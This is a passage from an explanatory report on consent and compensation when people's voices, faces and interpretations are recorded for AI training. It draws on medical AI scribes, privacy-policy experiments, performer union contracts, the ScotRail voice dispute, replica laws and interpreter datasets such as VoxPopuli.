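- Patients may trust doctors and hospitals less, above all in communities that medicine has treated badly.
- Patients may censor themselves and leave out something the doctor needs to know.
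- A joke or offhand remark, kept word for word, may obstruct care or cost a patient a service.
- Lawyers may demand the recordings, which may also include bystanders.
- Some patients cannot consent, and a relative who decides for them complicates the process.
- Staff will lose time to questions about the technology.
- Insurers or others may get access, and a record of violence by a partner could put a patient in danger.
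- Recognition errors may enter the medical record, particularly when patients use an interpreter or speak English as a second language.

A doctor who asks a patient for consent to record would have to explain where the audio goes and how to exclude a particular sentence, during an appointment meant for something else. Wilcox adds that following the legal procedure may not be enough for a patient-centred process. Even patients who fully understand the consent form may receive worse care if they censor themselves, a risk that consent forms for research rarely mention.

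The physicians were making predictions about an assistant that did not exist. Clinics now use similar software, known as AI scribes, and later evidence partly supports those predictions. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self censor* (2026) reports on research with patients and clinicians, which found that patients were likely to self-censor about mental and sexual health. Most clinicians felt that their rapport with patients had not changed. But they were short of time when asking for consent and unsure which details to include, while 96.1 per cent of patients rated details of how the audio was used and where it was sent as very important.

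In emergencies, doctors may not be able to ask for consent. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) considers AI recording during the resuscitation of children, when parents are in acute distress and staff are trying to keep the child alive. Doctors often have to postpone the discussion until the child is stable, and some guidance accepts that they may have to presume consent. Presuming consent is defensible for a recording that helps with treatment, but not for training a model, which can wait until a parent is able to answer.

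Patients can refuse when asked at a calmer moment. In one of the online posts analysed in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026), a person described feeling uncomfortable when asked to sign a consent form for the recording of therapy sessions, and declining. Other posters doubted that patients always know when a clinic is recording them. People are more likely to post about bad experiences, so these comments, like the interviews, are weak evidence of how common such experiences are.

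### Whether people read what they accept

Online, consent usually means pressing a button next to a link, with no one there to answer questions. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and invited 543 university students to join it. Of these students, 74 per cent signed up without opening the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Every student had to open the terms of service, and 93 per cent accepted them. One clause required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and another covered sharing data with employers and the National Security Agency. Both clauses were missed by 98 per cent of the students.

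*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a second experiment, run in 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. This time the privacy policy let NameDrop switch on the camera or microphone of a user's device at any time and record without further notice. Of the 500 participants, 388 accepted the policy without opening it and another 69 accepted it after opening it. When the researchers asked everyone for their concerns, one person mentioned the recording clause and four mentioned a clause in the terms that required users to give up a kidney.

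These figures probably exaggerate how often people miss such clauses. The question was open-ended, so people may have noticed a clause and not written about it, and a kidney clause is easy to dismiss as a joke or as unenforceable. Participants also thought they were reviewing a website before its launch and could delete the account afterwards, so they had little reason to be careful. The reading times are harder to explain away. The 112 people who opened the policy spent a median of 24 seconds on 7,727 words. In the same survey, participants estimated they had spent more than 16 minutes reading Facebook's policy when they joined. Surveys that ask people whether they read such documents are therefore very unreliable.

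People who opened the policy were more likely to refuse it, with 43 of the 112 saying no. Those who refused may have been warier to begin with, and they spent no longer reading than those who accepted.

### Shorter notices, videos and quizzes

If people skip long documents, a more attractive notice might help. *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent* (Ling, 2024) tested this with 435 people aged 13 to 24. Half watched a 90-second TikTok-style video about a study to help people quit vaping, and half read a written form with the same information. On 11 questions, the video group averaged 8.84 correct answers and the reading group 8.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the video group were satisfied with the process (83 against 76 per cent).

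On the separate questions, 59 per cent of people who watched the video recognised that taking part carried a small risk to their privacy, against 50 per cent of those who read the written form. Those who read the form did better on how often they would have to fill in surveys. With 11 questions, some differences of this size will appear by chance. But in both groups at least four people in ten missed the privacy risk, which is the main risk for anyone whose voice or face goes into a dataset.

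Studies of other formats have had similar results. Méndez and Such (2026) tested "scrollytelling", in which a privacy policy unfolds as an illustrated story while the reader scrolls. People understood it about as well as most other formats, and changes in trust were small and inconclusive. In Canada, Obar and Gelb showed focus groups four TikTok-style videos about AI and privacy, which they present in full in *Video Notice Design to Support Meaningful Consent Online*. Participants preferred live-action clips of under a minute to written policies, and some said a video might lead them to read the text. The study measured what people liked, and Ling's results suggest that people do not necessarily understand a format better when they like it more.

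There is better evidence that slowing people down works. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents of young children to decide whether their child could use a learning website. Each parent saw the privacy policy in one of six randomly assigned designs, then took a six-question quiz without being able to look back at the policy. Parents needed five correct answers to pass.

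| Design of the policy | Parents | Average score | Passed first time | Could agree after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46 | 52% | 17.4% | Yes |
| Key terms highlighted | 47 | 54% | 19.1% | Yes |
| Highlighted, with short explanations | 48 | 54% | 20.8% | No |
| Plain text, then slides shown for at least 5 seconds each | 48 | 60% | 41.7% | No |
| Highlighted, on six timed pages | 49 | 63% | 30.6% | Yes |
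| Highlighted, with explanations, on six timed pages | 55 | 52% | 14.5% | No |

The slides did best, and parents spent a median of 70 seconds on the policy with them, against 10 seconds with plain text. The last design in the table also made people wait and explained the terms, yet fewer parents passed with it than with plain text. When the researchers compared the designs in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons, the only reliable difference was between the slides and that last design. Even with the slides, more than half of parents failed at the first attempt. Parents whose schooling ended at high school passed less often (12 per cent) than those with graduate degrees (32 per cent).

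The parents' confidence did not match their scores. In the plain-text group, parents reported having read the whole policy or understood it in about 80 per cent of their answers to the two exit survey questions about this.

In three of the designs, parents who failed the quiz could still agree to the policy, and 97.3 per cent of them did. Ma and colleagues conclude, correctly, that a click can record agreement without understanding. But these parents saw the correct answers before they decided, so some may have understood the terms by then. Parents who passed the quiz in those designs agreed about as often (31 of 32), so knowing the terms seems to have made no difference to the decision, perhaps because the website was harmless or because none of their children would actually use it.

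Almost fifty years ago, the Belmont commission suggested a short test of understanding, but these results show that requiring people to pass one can exclude many of them. Parents who failed the quiz in the other three designs got a second attempt, and most of them improved, but the majority still failed and could not consent. A speech project that applied the same rule would turn away many willing speakers, especially those with less education, whose voices existing datasets may already lack. For a dataset whose uses include voice cloning, a team could test only two or three facts, such as who can download the recording and whether software could imitate the speaker, and let people try until they get them right.

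### Agreeing to AI training in particular

None of these experiments asked people to agree to AI training. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two that did, both built on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Some participants could choose whether their decisions would train an AI for later players, and could read how the training worked. Most agreed to the training, and most chose not to read about it. Those who agreed without reading played like people who knew nothing about any AI, while those who did read rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, longer explanations did not hold people's attention for longer than brief ones.

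*Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (WashU, 2024) describes five earlier experiments by the same team, with 200 to 300 people each. Players who thought they were training a bot held out more often for a fair share, even when it cost them money. The newer results suggest that the notice alone does not produce this effect. However, participants chose whether to read, so the readers may simply have been people who care more about fairness.

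If most people agree to be recorded without looking at the disclosure, their agreement is a poor sign of informed consent, and a longer disclosure is unlikely to change that. Developers may also be worse off when people do look, because informed participants produce different data, just as the physicians expected recorded patients to speak differently. A company that wants natural speech therefore has a reason to keep its explanation easy to skip. The game involved only small sums and did not record anyone's face or voice, so the share of people who agree to be recorded would probably differ.

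### Which uses people accept, and at what price

Surveys can reach more people and cover uses that do not yet exist, but they record only what people say they want. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin asked people in 2025 whether companies should be able to train models on public data without explicit consent. Of 212 members of the public, 90 per cent were opposed and 4 per cent in favour, compared with 64 per cent and 31 per cent of 76 people who research or build AI. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange website, and most were European. The exact percentages therefore do not describe any country, but the gap between the groups is large enough to take seriously. The question concerned the consent of copyright holders, who are often not the people in a recording.

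People are much more willing to give recordings when someone asks them and gives a reason. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) surveyed 212 people in four parts of the United States about speech recognition that works poorly for their dialects. Of these, 75.5 per cent would give voice samples to improve it, 17.9 per cent might, and 6.6 per cent would not. Willingness ranged from 62 per cent in Atlanta to 88 per cent in Miami Beach. A person can object to companies taking recordings and still be happy to give one. But the survey asked about a use that would benefit the speakers themselves, so its result would not justify cloning their voices or selling the samples.

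There is less evidence on price, and most of it is indirect. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) found this effect at low prices, but it studied posts on X, which reveal less of a person's body than a recording does. Its participants had one minute to read and accept the study's consent terms before the survey shut them out. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* that people overbid for labels disclosing how an AI service treats their privacy. The researchers attribute people's avoidance of personalised AI partly to uncertainty about leaks, which suggests that clear terms have value in themselves.

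Actual deals show what some sellers accept, but not what they would have refused. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on men and women who film themselves doing housework so that robots can learn it. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes a woman who recorded for one day and now receives nearly $5,000 a month from AI companies. At the rate Wanzare and colleagues paid in Kenya, a speaker would need more than 300 hours of approved audio every month to earn as much. Magazines choose cases like hers because they are unusual. She is also selling a trained voice under terms that keep paying, whereas each Kenyan speaker was one of thousands. The man behind the voice assistant had a trained voice too, but he sold it permanently in a single session.

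## Performers' contracts and union agreements

The man behind the voice assistant sold his recordings permanently, but an American actor who records an advertisement under a union contract licenses it for a limited time. SAG-AFTRA, the main US union for screen and voice actors, negotiates the terms with a committee that represents advertisers and their agencies. The actor earns a session fee for the work and use fees that depend on where the advertisement runs and for how long. An advertiser, for example, pays at least $7,500 in use fees to run a voice-over on streaming platforms for a year.

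SAG-AFTRA's (2025) Commercials Contract with advertisers lets most advertisements run for no more than 24 months. To keep using one after that, the advertiser must negotiate with the actor and get consent again. If the advertiser cannot find the actor, the union has 30 days to try. If the union also fails, the advertiser may renew at the previous rate. Makers of AI datasets could borrow this rule for people who don't reply to a request for renewed consent, though the rule is fair to actors only because the advertiser has to keep paying them.

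### Old clauses and new uses

Much voice work happens outside union contracts. Companies that commission audiobooks, training videos or telephone menus often pay a single fee, called a buyout, for all uses in all media, including media not yet invented. Film companies adopted such broad wording because earlier contracts had left it unclear whether they could sell a film to television or on video.

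Companies that want to train AI on old recordings can read the clause literally and argue that they own the recordings, that the contract sets no limit on their use, and that copying them into a training set is a use. Performers can answer that a medium is a way of bringing a performance to an audience, that nobody hears the performance during training, and that the resulting model may compete with them for work. This answer is strong when the clause lists media but weaker when it allows any purpose or any technology, as the voice assistant contract did. Several performers have taken such disputes to court.

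Similar wording can also protect performers. Under the 2025 Commercials Contract, producers may not use computer-generated doubles made by "any technology now known or hereafter developed" to get around its terms.

Film studios usually own the copyright in the finished film, so an AI developer that wants to train on it asks the studio for a licence. The actors have a say only if their contract or another law gives them one.

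### To record, to train, to replicate

A buyout clause combines three permissions that a contract can grant separately. Permission to record lets the client make the recording and show it to an audience. Permission to train lets someone use the recording to adjust a model, which may never produce anything that sounds like the performer. Permission to replicate lets someone create a digital replica of the performer for performances they never gave. Refusing either training or replication does not prevent the other. For example, Kim and colleagues' system could imitate a speaker it had not been trained on from a three-second sample.

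SAG-AFTRA's recent agreements have separate wording for recording, training and replicas. Under its 2026 film and television agreement, producers may use audition recordings only "for casting purposes" and need written consent before making one public, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Under the commercials terms, as summarized by SAG-AFTRA (2025), producers may not use actors' work "to train a GAI [generative AI] system without consent of the Union". For replicas, the producer must give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. Without one, the actor's consent covers only the kinds of editing that producers have traditionally done.

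An actor without a union could ask for the same separation in three sentences, such as "The client may broadcast the recording for two years. The client may not use it to train any AI model or allow others to do so. The client may imitate the actor's voice only to correct lines in this advertisement, and only with the actor's written approval each time."

### What SAG-AFTRA has won

In 2023 SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days, partly over AI, and won rules on consent and pay for replicas in film and television, but no rule on training. In its *Instagram Live Q&A on AI*, the union told members that none of the Hollywood unions had obtained express consent for training. It said it kept the right to argue that training on covered work was prohibited, though the contract would not mention this.

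The 2025 Commercials Contract was a step forward, and SAG-AFTRA's *Board Approves Commercials Contracts* presents its terms as the union's first restrictions on training. The union, not the actor, gives or refuses consent. It could therefore agree to training that an actor objects to, and an actor who wants to sell training rights to a particular advertisement cannot do so alone. The restrictions bind only producers and those they authorise, so they do not stop others from scraping the advertisement from YouTube.

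The contract's replica terms are much more detailed. Producers must make reasonable efforts to ask for consent 48 hours ahead, or 24 hours ahead if they hire the actor late. If a producer asks only on the day and the actor refuses in good faith, the producer may end the job but must pay for the day. Each advertisement with a replica performance earns the actor at least 1.5 session fees, unless the original session pay already covered it, plus the usual use fees. Consent lapses during any strike.

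The producer may keep the replica until the last advertisement that uses it expires, and may then negotiate extensions of up to 24 months each. When permission ends, the producer has 90 days to delete every copy and certify the deletion in writing. The contract defines a digital replica as a computer program that can generate new performances, so the producer must delete the program as well as the recordings it came from. None of the dataset withdrawal terms described earlier requires as much. The rule is practical because the program imitates one person, so a company can delete it without retraining a model that thousands of others helped to build.

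Video game performers ratified their agreement in July 2025, after a strike over AI that lasted most of a year. According to Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, consent to the use of a digital replica must be in a separate document or a specially signed rider. The employer must describe the use, including whether the replica will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether it will speak profanity or racial slurs. In most cases, an employer cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires the performer.

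The game company pays for a voice replica by the line of generated dialogue, with a line counted as about ten words. Within 90 days of a game's release, it must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. The company's report addresses the actors' complaint to Sharma and colleagues that they could check a client's compliance only by chance. But it covers only the use of replicas, and Technology Law's breakdown lists no limit on training.

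The two sides disagreed over older recordings in these negotiations. SAG-AFTRA (2025) proposed that the rules cover new replicas "regardless of when the underlying performances were rendered". The final agreement has a separate category for replicas that companies make from material recorded outside the agreement, or by prompting an AI system with a performer's name. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) explains that companies may make these replicas but still need consent in most cases, and that pay is negotiable.

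The film and television agreement took effect on 1 July 2026 and runs for four years. Its most important change for later reuse is that producers must get an actor's consent before using their replica to dub a performance into another language, for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027. The 2023 terms allowed this without consent. The new agreement also treats a replica that a producer builds from ordinary footage like one made from a scan. If a producer uses a replica that someone else made, the actor must now receive at least the daily minimum, and residuals (payments for reruns and other later uses) where a live performance would earn them.

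The biometric clause is narrower than its title. It bars producers from using fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the production, but the Association of Talent Agents does not list voiceprints or face measurements, which matter much more for replicas.

According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the 2026 Hollywood agreements give more attention to AI training and licensing. The actors' agreement requires a producer that licenses performances for AI training to notify SAG-AFTRA in writing and, if the union asks, to meet and discuss the deal, including any payment to performers. These requirements apply only if the licensee is an unaffiliated company, the producer receives compensation, and the AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trains its own model, or lets a sister company do so, need not notify anyone under this clause. Even when the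 clause applies, the union cannot veto the licence and the producer need not tell the actors.

Advertisers probably gave up more because a finished campaign has little further value, whereas AI developers might pay for a studio's archive.

| Agreement | Consent to a replica | Minimum pay for a replica | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercials, 2025 | Signed, with a specific description | 1.5 session fees per advertisement, plus use fees | Only with the union's consent |
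| US video games, 2025 | Signed separately, with a specific description | By the line for voices | No limit listed by Technology Law |
| US film and television, 2026 | Required, with dubbing added for shoots from July 2027 | Daily minimum for a replica made elsewhere | Notice to the union and a meeting, for some licences |
| UK film and television, 2026 offer | Separate for each project | Not reported | No limit reported |

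### How free the consent is

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) tells members that a producer can decline to hire an actor who refuses a replica. The union points out that producers were already making scans a condition of employment and that actors now at least learn of this beforehand. This leaves actors better informed but does little to make their consent voluntary. Since 2026 a producer must be able to state a business reason for requesting a scan, but it does not have to volunteer the reason.

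Collective bargaining is meant to make up for this weakness, since a union can refuse terms that a single actor cannot. Its authority depends on members taking part. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91.42 per cent of returned ballots favoured the film and television deal, but *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) puts turnout at only about 19 per cent of eligible members. About one eligible member in six therefore voted for the deal, which covered pay and pensions as well as AI. Contracts are normally approved this way, but the result is little evidence of whether individual actors accept the AI terms.

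### Equity in the United Kingdom

Equity, the UK performers' union, asked Pact, the trade body for independent film and television producers, for more protection on AI training than SAG-AFTRA obtained from the studios. 4RFV's *Nearly 1.5k Actors Send Open Letter To Pact On AI* (2025) reports that almost 1,500 actors signed a letter to Pact in June 2025 refusing any deal without key AI protections. The talks made good progress on replicas, but The Canary reported that Pact had not given adequate assurances on the use of performances and scans for training.

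Equity wanted to bar producers, content owners and third parties from training on performers' data without informed consent. According to Screen Daily, Pact said such protections were difficult to agree when the future of AI was so uncertain. But a rule that producers must ask first does not depend on any forecast, though uncertainty is a good reason not to fix a price for training. In a December 2025 ballot, Equity's members indicated that they would refuse digital scans on set to secure better terms.

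Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* quotes Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, calling the SAG-AFTRA film deal "a clear global minimum standard". In November 2026 Equity and Pact reached an agreement under which producers obtain consent to a replica for one specific project, rather than the "blanket consent" described in Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026). Its ban on using replicas during a strike follows the American clause almost word for word.

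Neither Cedar News nor Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, mentions any limit on training, the demand that Pact had left unanswered a year earlier. Equity recommended the offer to almost 8,000 members in a ballot that closed on 30 November 2026. The offer also included a 24 per cent rise in pay rates for the biggest films, so members could not vote on the AI terms alone.

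Equity described these as the first collective AI protections in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026). The claim needs qualifying, because Equity members in Wales had voted in June 2026 for an agreement covering pay and AI in programmes for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*.

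### Gayanne Potter and the train announcer

In 2021 the Scottish voiceover artist Gayanne Potter made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a company that sells synthetic voices. She believed they were for accessibility and e-learning software. ReadSpeaker used them to build a voice called Iona, which ScotRail, Scotland's publicly owned train operator, began using for announcements on some trains. After the BBC reported the story in May 2025, Potter asked ScotRail to remove the voice. She said she had already spent years trying to have her data removed.

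ReadSpeaker answered that it had a contract to use Gayanne Potter's voice. The BBC's *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains* quotes the company as saying it had "comprehensively addressed" her concerns with her lawyer several times. ScotRail at first treated the matter as one between her and ReadSpeaker, according to her representative, quoted in The Independent. Equity supported Potter. In Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*, Equity official Liam Budd condemned companies that make replicas under contracts that predate generative AI or were not written for that purpose. He added that she now had to compete for work with a poor copy of her own voice.

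Potter's account and ReadSpeaker's may both be accurate. Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*, writes that Potter's contract allowed ReadSpeaker to sell her voice for AI purposes and that Potter did not know this. Of the three permissions, she gave the first, for recording, and at least part of the second, for synthetic speech, since software that reads lessons aloud needs a voice. She objected to the purpose and the customer. Even a clause limiting use to "accessibility" might not have settled the dispute, because ScotRail could argue that spoken announcements help blind passengers. A list of permitted products, or a right to approve each customer, would have protected her better.

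The contract may also explain why she could not simply withdraw. Under UK data protection law, which closely follows the GDPR, a company whose legal basis for using someone's data is a contract with that person does not need their consent and can refuse a request to withdraw it. Equity maintains that such use infringes its members' data protection rights.

Public pressure achieved more than Potter's legal requests had. The First Minister, John Swinney, said in June that ScotRail was "fixing" the problem, and in August ScotRail announced that it would replace Iona. The new voice, launched that December, is also synthetic. It is based on Vannessa Sloan, an employee whom passengers already knew from station announcements. ScotRail built it with ReadSpeaker again and called it "ethically produced", as Rail Technology Magazine reports. Sloan probably understood the purpose much better than Potter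 did, because she was recording for a known employer and a known use. However, the request also came from her own employer. Replacing Iona did not oblige ReadSpeaker to delete Potter's voice or stop selling it to others.

### Child voice actors and the franchise clause

On 22 June 2026 the Agents of Young Performers Association's *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026) accused a major studio of refusing to remove an AI clause from contracts for children who voice a long-running animated series. The agents said the clause would let the studio use a child's voice in all commercial assets of the franchise. The letter had more than 900 signatures within three days and later passed 2,000, of which nearly 1,800 were verified.

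The agents did not name the studio, but Deadline identified it as Hasbro and the series as *Peppa Pig*. According to eWeek's *Peppa Pig's AI Voice Fight Raises a Bigger Question About Child Actors*, Hasbro declined to discuss particular contracts. It said protecting child performers was central to its identity and promised to use AI responsibly and openly as industry standards develop. In its statement, Hasbro did not confirm or deny the clause or promise to drop it.

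A studio has a commercial motive for such a clause. Children's voices change, so a long-running series has to recast its young characters. With a replica, a character could keep the same voice indefinitely, including in games and toys, without another recording session. That would also take work from the next child and income from the agents who signed the letter, so the agents had a financial interest as well as a moral one.

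The agents' main argument, which does not depend on that interest, is that a parent can agree to a recording session that ends the same day, but a replica of the child's voice may still be in use when the child is 30. They therefore say a parent's signature should not count as a "blanket licence to capture, clone, train, or reuse a child's voice indefinitely", and they want to exempt children from all AI use. This would be easy to enforce, but it would also prevent a studio from using AI to fix one mispronounced word, even with the family's agreement. A narrower rule could limit replicas to the episode the child recorded and require their deletion when the child turns 18, unless the performer then agrees to keep them.

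Union terms give children little protection against being replicated. The 2026 SAG-AFTRA agreement prohibits replicas that show a child nude or in simulated sexual activity, but otherwise lets a producer replicate a child with consent, which a parent would normally give.

### Paying actors for training data

Some companies hire performers to produce training data. In the summer of 2023, during the SAG-AFTRA strike, the London company Realeyes, which sells software that interprets facial expressions, recorded actors in Los Angeles portraying emotions. The footage was for its own systems and for Meta's work on avatars. In October, MIT Technology Review reported that the actors were paid about $150 an hour. The recruiters promised that the companies would not use anyone's individual likeness commercially, but the data licence allowed the companies to use the actors' faces, voices and expressions,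 and anything derived from them, for almost any purpose as long as they did not reproduce a particular person.

The promise and the licence are consistent because the actors refused permission to replicate them but gave almost unlimited permission to train on their footage. The promise addressed the fear of digital doubles, which was prominent during the strike, but not the possibility that an avatar resembling nobody could take acting jobs. An actor who read only the promise could easily have missed the difference between replication and training. The pay of $150 an hour for a two-hour session was good for a day's work but low for a permanent licence, since the actors would earn nothing more however often the companies used the footage.

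The sessions were better than scraping in that the actors knew they were making material for AI and could decline. They may have been less free to decline than usual, since the strike had stopped most of their other work. Meta continued to pay for such recordings, including those of professional actors in its 2025 Seamless Interaction dataset.

Realeyes now markets consent as a commercial advantage. Its *Why Ethical Human Data is a Business Imperative* argues that scraped data is a legal liability, and promises clients participant consent, fair pay and professional actors recorded in Hollywood. The company also offers a ready-made library with recordings of more than 6 million people in 94 countries. It lists no pay rates or withdrawal terms. The recordings are reused for each new client, so the value of the original consent depends on whether participants knew that Realeyes would license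 them to companies it could not yet name.

### Laws that void vague replica clauses

California's AB 2602, which took effect in January 2025, limits what employers and clients can do with an unclear clause. CBS News summarises it as requiring labour contracts to specify whether there will be AI replicas. Its effect is narrower: a court will not enforce certain clauses. The law covers agreements for personal or professional services, and a clause fails only if it meets three conditions:

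- It allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated clearly stated replica terms nor a union agreement that covers replicas.

The law applies to replica performances made since it took effect, even if the contract is older. It could help someone who signed a buyout in 2010 and whose client is now generating new audiobooks in their voice. It is less certain to help the man behind the voice assistant, because the company could argue that no one would ever have recorded every possible answer in person, so the synthetic voice did not replace his work. New York has a similar law. A companion California law, AB 1836, requires the estate's consent for commercial replicas of dead performers.

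AB 2602 does not cover training. A clause that lets a company train any model on a recording remains enforceable under it if the output does not identifiably imitate the person, so the Realeyes licence would probably have survived. The law also does not require anyone to tell performers that a replica exists, and it does not protect them from people they have no contract with, such as the person who cloned an actor's voice for a video game. It still allows a vague clause if the performer had a lawyer, on the assumption that the lawyer explained it.

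Britain has no statutory right in one's own voice. In August 2026 more than 80 performers backed a campaign for one, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The article also reports that Denmark has passed a law that lets people demand the removal of unauthorised imitations of their face, body or voice and seek compensation. On 30 November, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors asked the British government for "personality rights" in a letter organised by Equity, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

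The letter's statement that there are currently no protections is too strong, since Equity itself invoked data protection law for Potter. Such a right would still help people who never signed anything, whom AB 2602 leaves out. It would let them object to a replica after someone has made it, but many of the recordings that train AI never lead to a recognisable replica.

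## Interpreters, spoken and signed

An interpreter's recordings can train a system that takes over interpreting work without sounding or looking like the interpreter. A right to object to replicas would not protect against this. Machines already compete for some of this work. In February 2026, Ding (*Machine interpreting competitiveness*, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 26 interpreters, 14 of them professionals, who interpreted English speech into Chinese. When a politician read a prepared address, the best systems conveyed the meaning about as well as some of the professionals. In an unscripted interview, none came close to the stronger interpreters. Developers can also train such systems on translated text and subtitles, so the results do not show how much these five systems learned from interpreters' recordings.

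### Why developers want interpreting

A translation system learns from pairs of equivalent sentences in two languages. Written pairs are plentiful, but spoken pairs are scarce because people rarely say the same thing aloud in two languages. Simultaneous interpreters produce them for a living, speaking a few seconds behind the person they interpret. Signing paired with text is equally scarce, and sign-language interpreters on television supply hours of it that match the programme's subtitles.

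The European Parliament interprets its sessions into 24 languages and puts the audio on its website. At Facebook, Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021) built the *VoxPopuli* speech dataset using recordings from 2009 to 2020. They transcribed each interpretation with speech recognition software, which also timed every word. Software then compared each sentence of the original speech with the interpreter's words from about the same moment, paired it with the stretch closest in meaning, and rejected the pair if the match was poor. The team began with about 1,800 hours of transcribed speeches and ended with 17,300 hours of matching interpretation, because one speech can have a dozen or more interpreters.

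Interpreters have to keep up with the speaker, so they sometimes leave out details that a written translation keeps. One French speaker compared the forest lost each year to the area of Greece. The written translation includes the comparison, but the interpreter left it out. A system trained on interpreters' speech could learn which details to drop when time is short.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the interpreters' recordings helped a system that turns French speech into English text. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human translation. Their basic system scored 24.5 on parliamentary speech. Adding about 400 hours of interpreters speaking French, paired with transcripts of the English originals, raised the score to 31.1. Adding 3,000 hours of speech paired with a model's translations instead raised it only to 27.4.

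### Several people behind one recording

Suppose a Portuguese fishing company holds its annual meeting online. The chair speaks Portuguese, and one interpreter renders the speech in English. A Finnish interpreter who knows no Portuguese works from the English version, a practice called relay interpreting. An agency hired both interpreters, and the meeting platform records each language separately. Later, a developer asks the company for the recordings.

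The chair chose the original words and may have mentioned figures intended only for shareholders. Each interpreter chose the wording in their own language and spoke it. The company paid for the event and may have acquired rights through the agency. If a television channel broadcast the meeting, it would usually have rights in its recording too. In Europe, the chair and both interpreters could also rely on the GDPR, since the developer would be processing their personal data.

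None of these people can consent for the others. The Finnish interpreter cannot release the chair's figures, and the chair cannot agree to let a developer clone the interpreter's voice. Combining one person's words with another's voice is more sensitive in medical work. Interpreters normally speak in the first person, so a recording might contain "I stopped taking the tablets" in the voice of someone who has never taken them. One refusal also affects everyone else's recording, since a developer who wants paired recordings has little use for only one side.

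### The conference interpreters' rule

The *Memorandum concerning the use of recordings of interpretation at conferences* (1999, updated 2016) of the International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) prohibits recording interpreters without their knowledge and consent. Anyone who wants a recording must ask when they first contact the interpreters, and must put the agreement in writing. Each interpreter in a recorded language, including anyone whose version others use for relay, gets a separate contract. The speakers and the organiser may also have to give permission, which protects the interpreter from their claims.

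Under AIIC's 1999 memorandum, each contract must specify whether the use is commercial, how the client will distribute the recording, where and for how long, and what the client will pay. The interpreter keeps the rights to any use the contract does not list, whereas a buyout clause gives those rights to the client. The memorandum's examples of distribution are cassettes, printing and broadcasting, but its rule also covers newer uses. If a contract follows the memorandum and does not mention AI, the client has no permission to train on the recording.

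AIIC also wants interpreters whose fees depend on use to have enough information to check their payments. The voice actors in Sharma and colleagues' study had no such way to check on their clients. Interpreters hold the person who signed the contract responsible for unauthorised copies, even if someone in the audience made them, which gives the organiser a reason to keep recorders out of the room.

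The memorandum is guidance from a professional association, so it binds a client only through a contract. Its legal argument is that an interpretation becomes a translation once someone records it, and that the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protects translators as authors. But national law may give an employer the copyright in a staff interpreter's work. Copyright also protects the interpreter's wording, but a developer may want only the sound of the voice. In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets people who have lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right, and a developer may argue that this exception covers training.

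Clients often don't know the rule. Lester's *Recording, Consent and Copyrights* (2012) describes a conference in the United States where the company that hired the interpreters arranged to record them without telling them. Lester sent the company AIIC's material and an American industry guideline, which warns that recording "changes the very nature of the interaction" by adding a future use. The company then renegotiated the fee, but interpreters who don't notice a recording can't ask for this. Lester had been through the same thing more than 20 years earlier, and learned about the rule only because colleagues were upset.

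More recently, interpreters have begun to discuss AI training directly. Hof (2024), a member of a group that studies AI for AIIC's members, warns in *The Year in AI, Wrapped* that developers might scrape interpreters' voices and interpretations from the internet to train speech translation. Hof thinks AIIC should learn more about copyright, confidentiality and data protection. This is one member's view, and much of what Hof warns about had already happened with VoxPopuli three years earlier.

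Interpreters can also put other people's information at risk. Hof reports a survey of about 400 interpreters, mostly in Europe, in which up to 80 per cent of those working for private clients used some form of AI, most often for translation. About 10 per cent of the AI users took no steps to keep clients' material confidential. Only 15 per cent asked clients for permission to use the tools. A speaker's unpublished text may therefore reach an AI company through the interpreter, even if no one records the speech.

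### The European Parliament's interpreters

Wang and colleagues thank the European Union for creating and publishing the recordings. They say they took all available speeches without selecting topics or speakers, and that they paid the market price for transcription. They do not mention whether the interpreters knew about the dataset or agreed to it.

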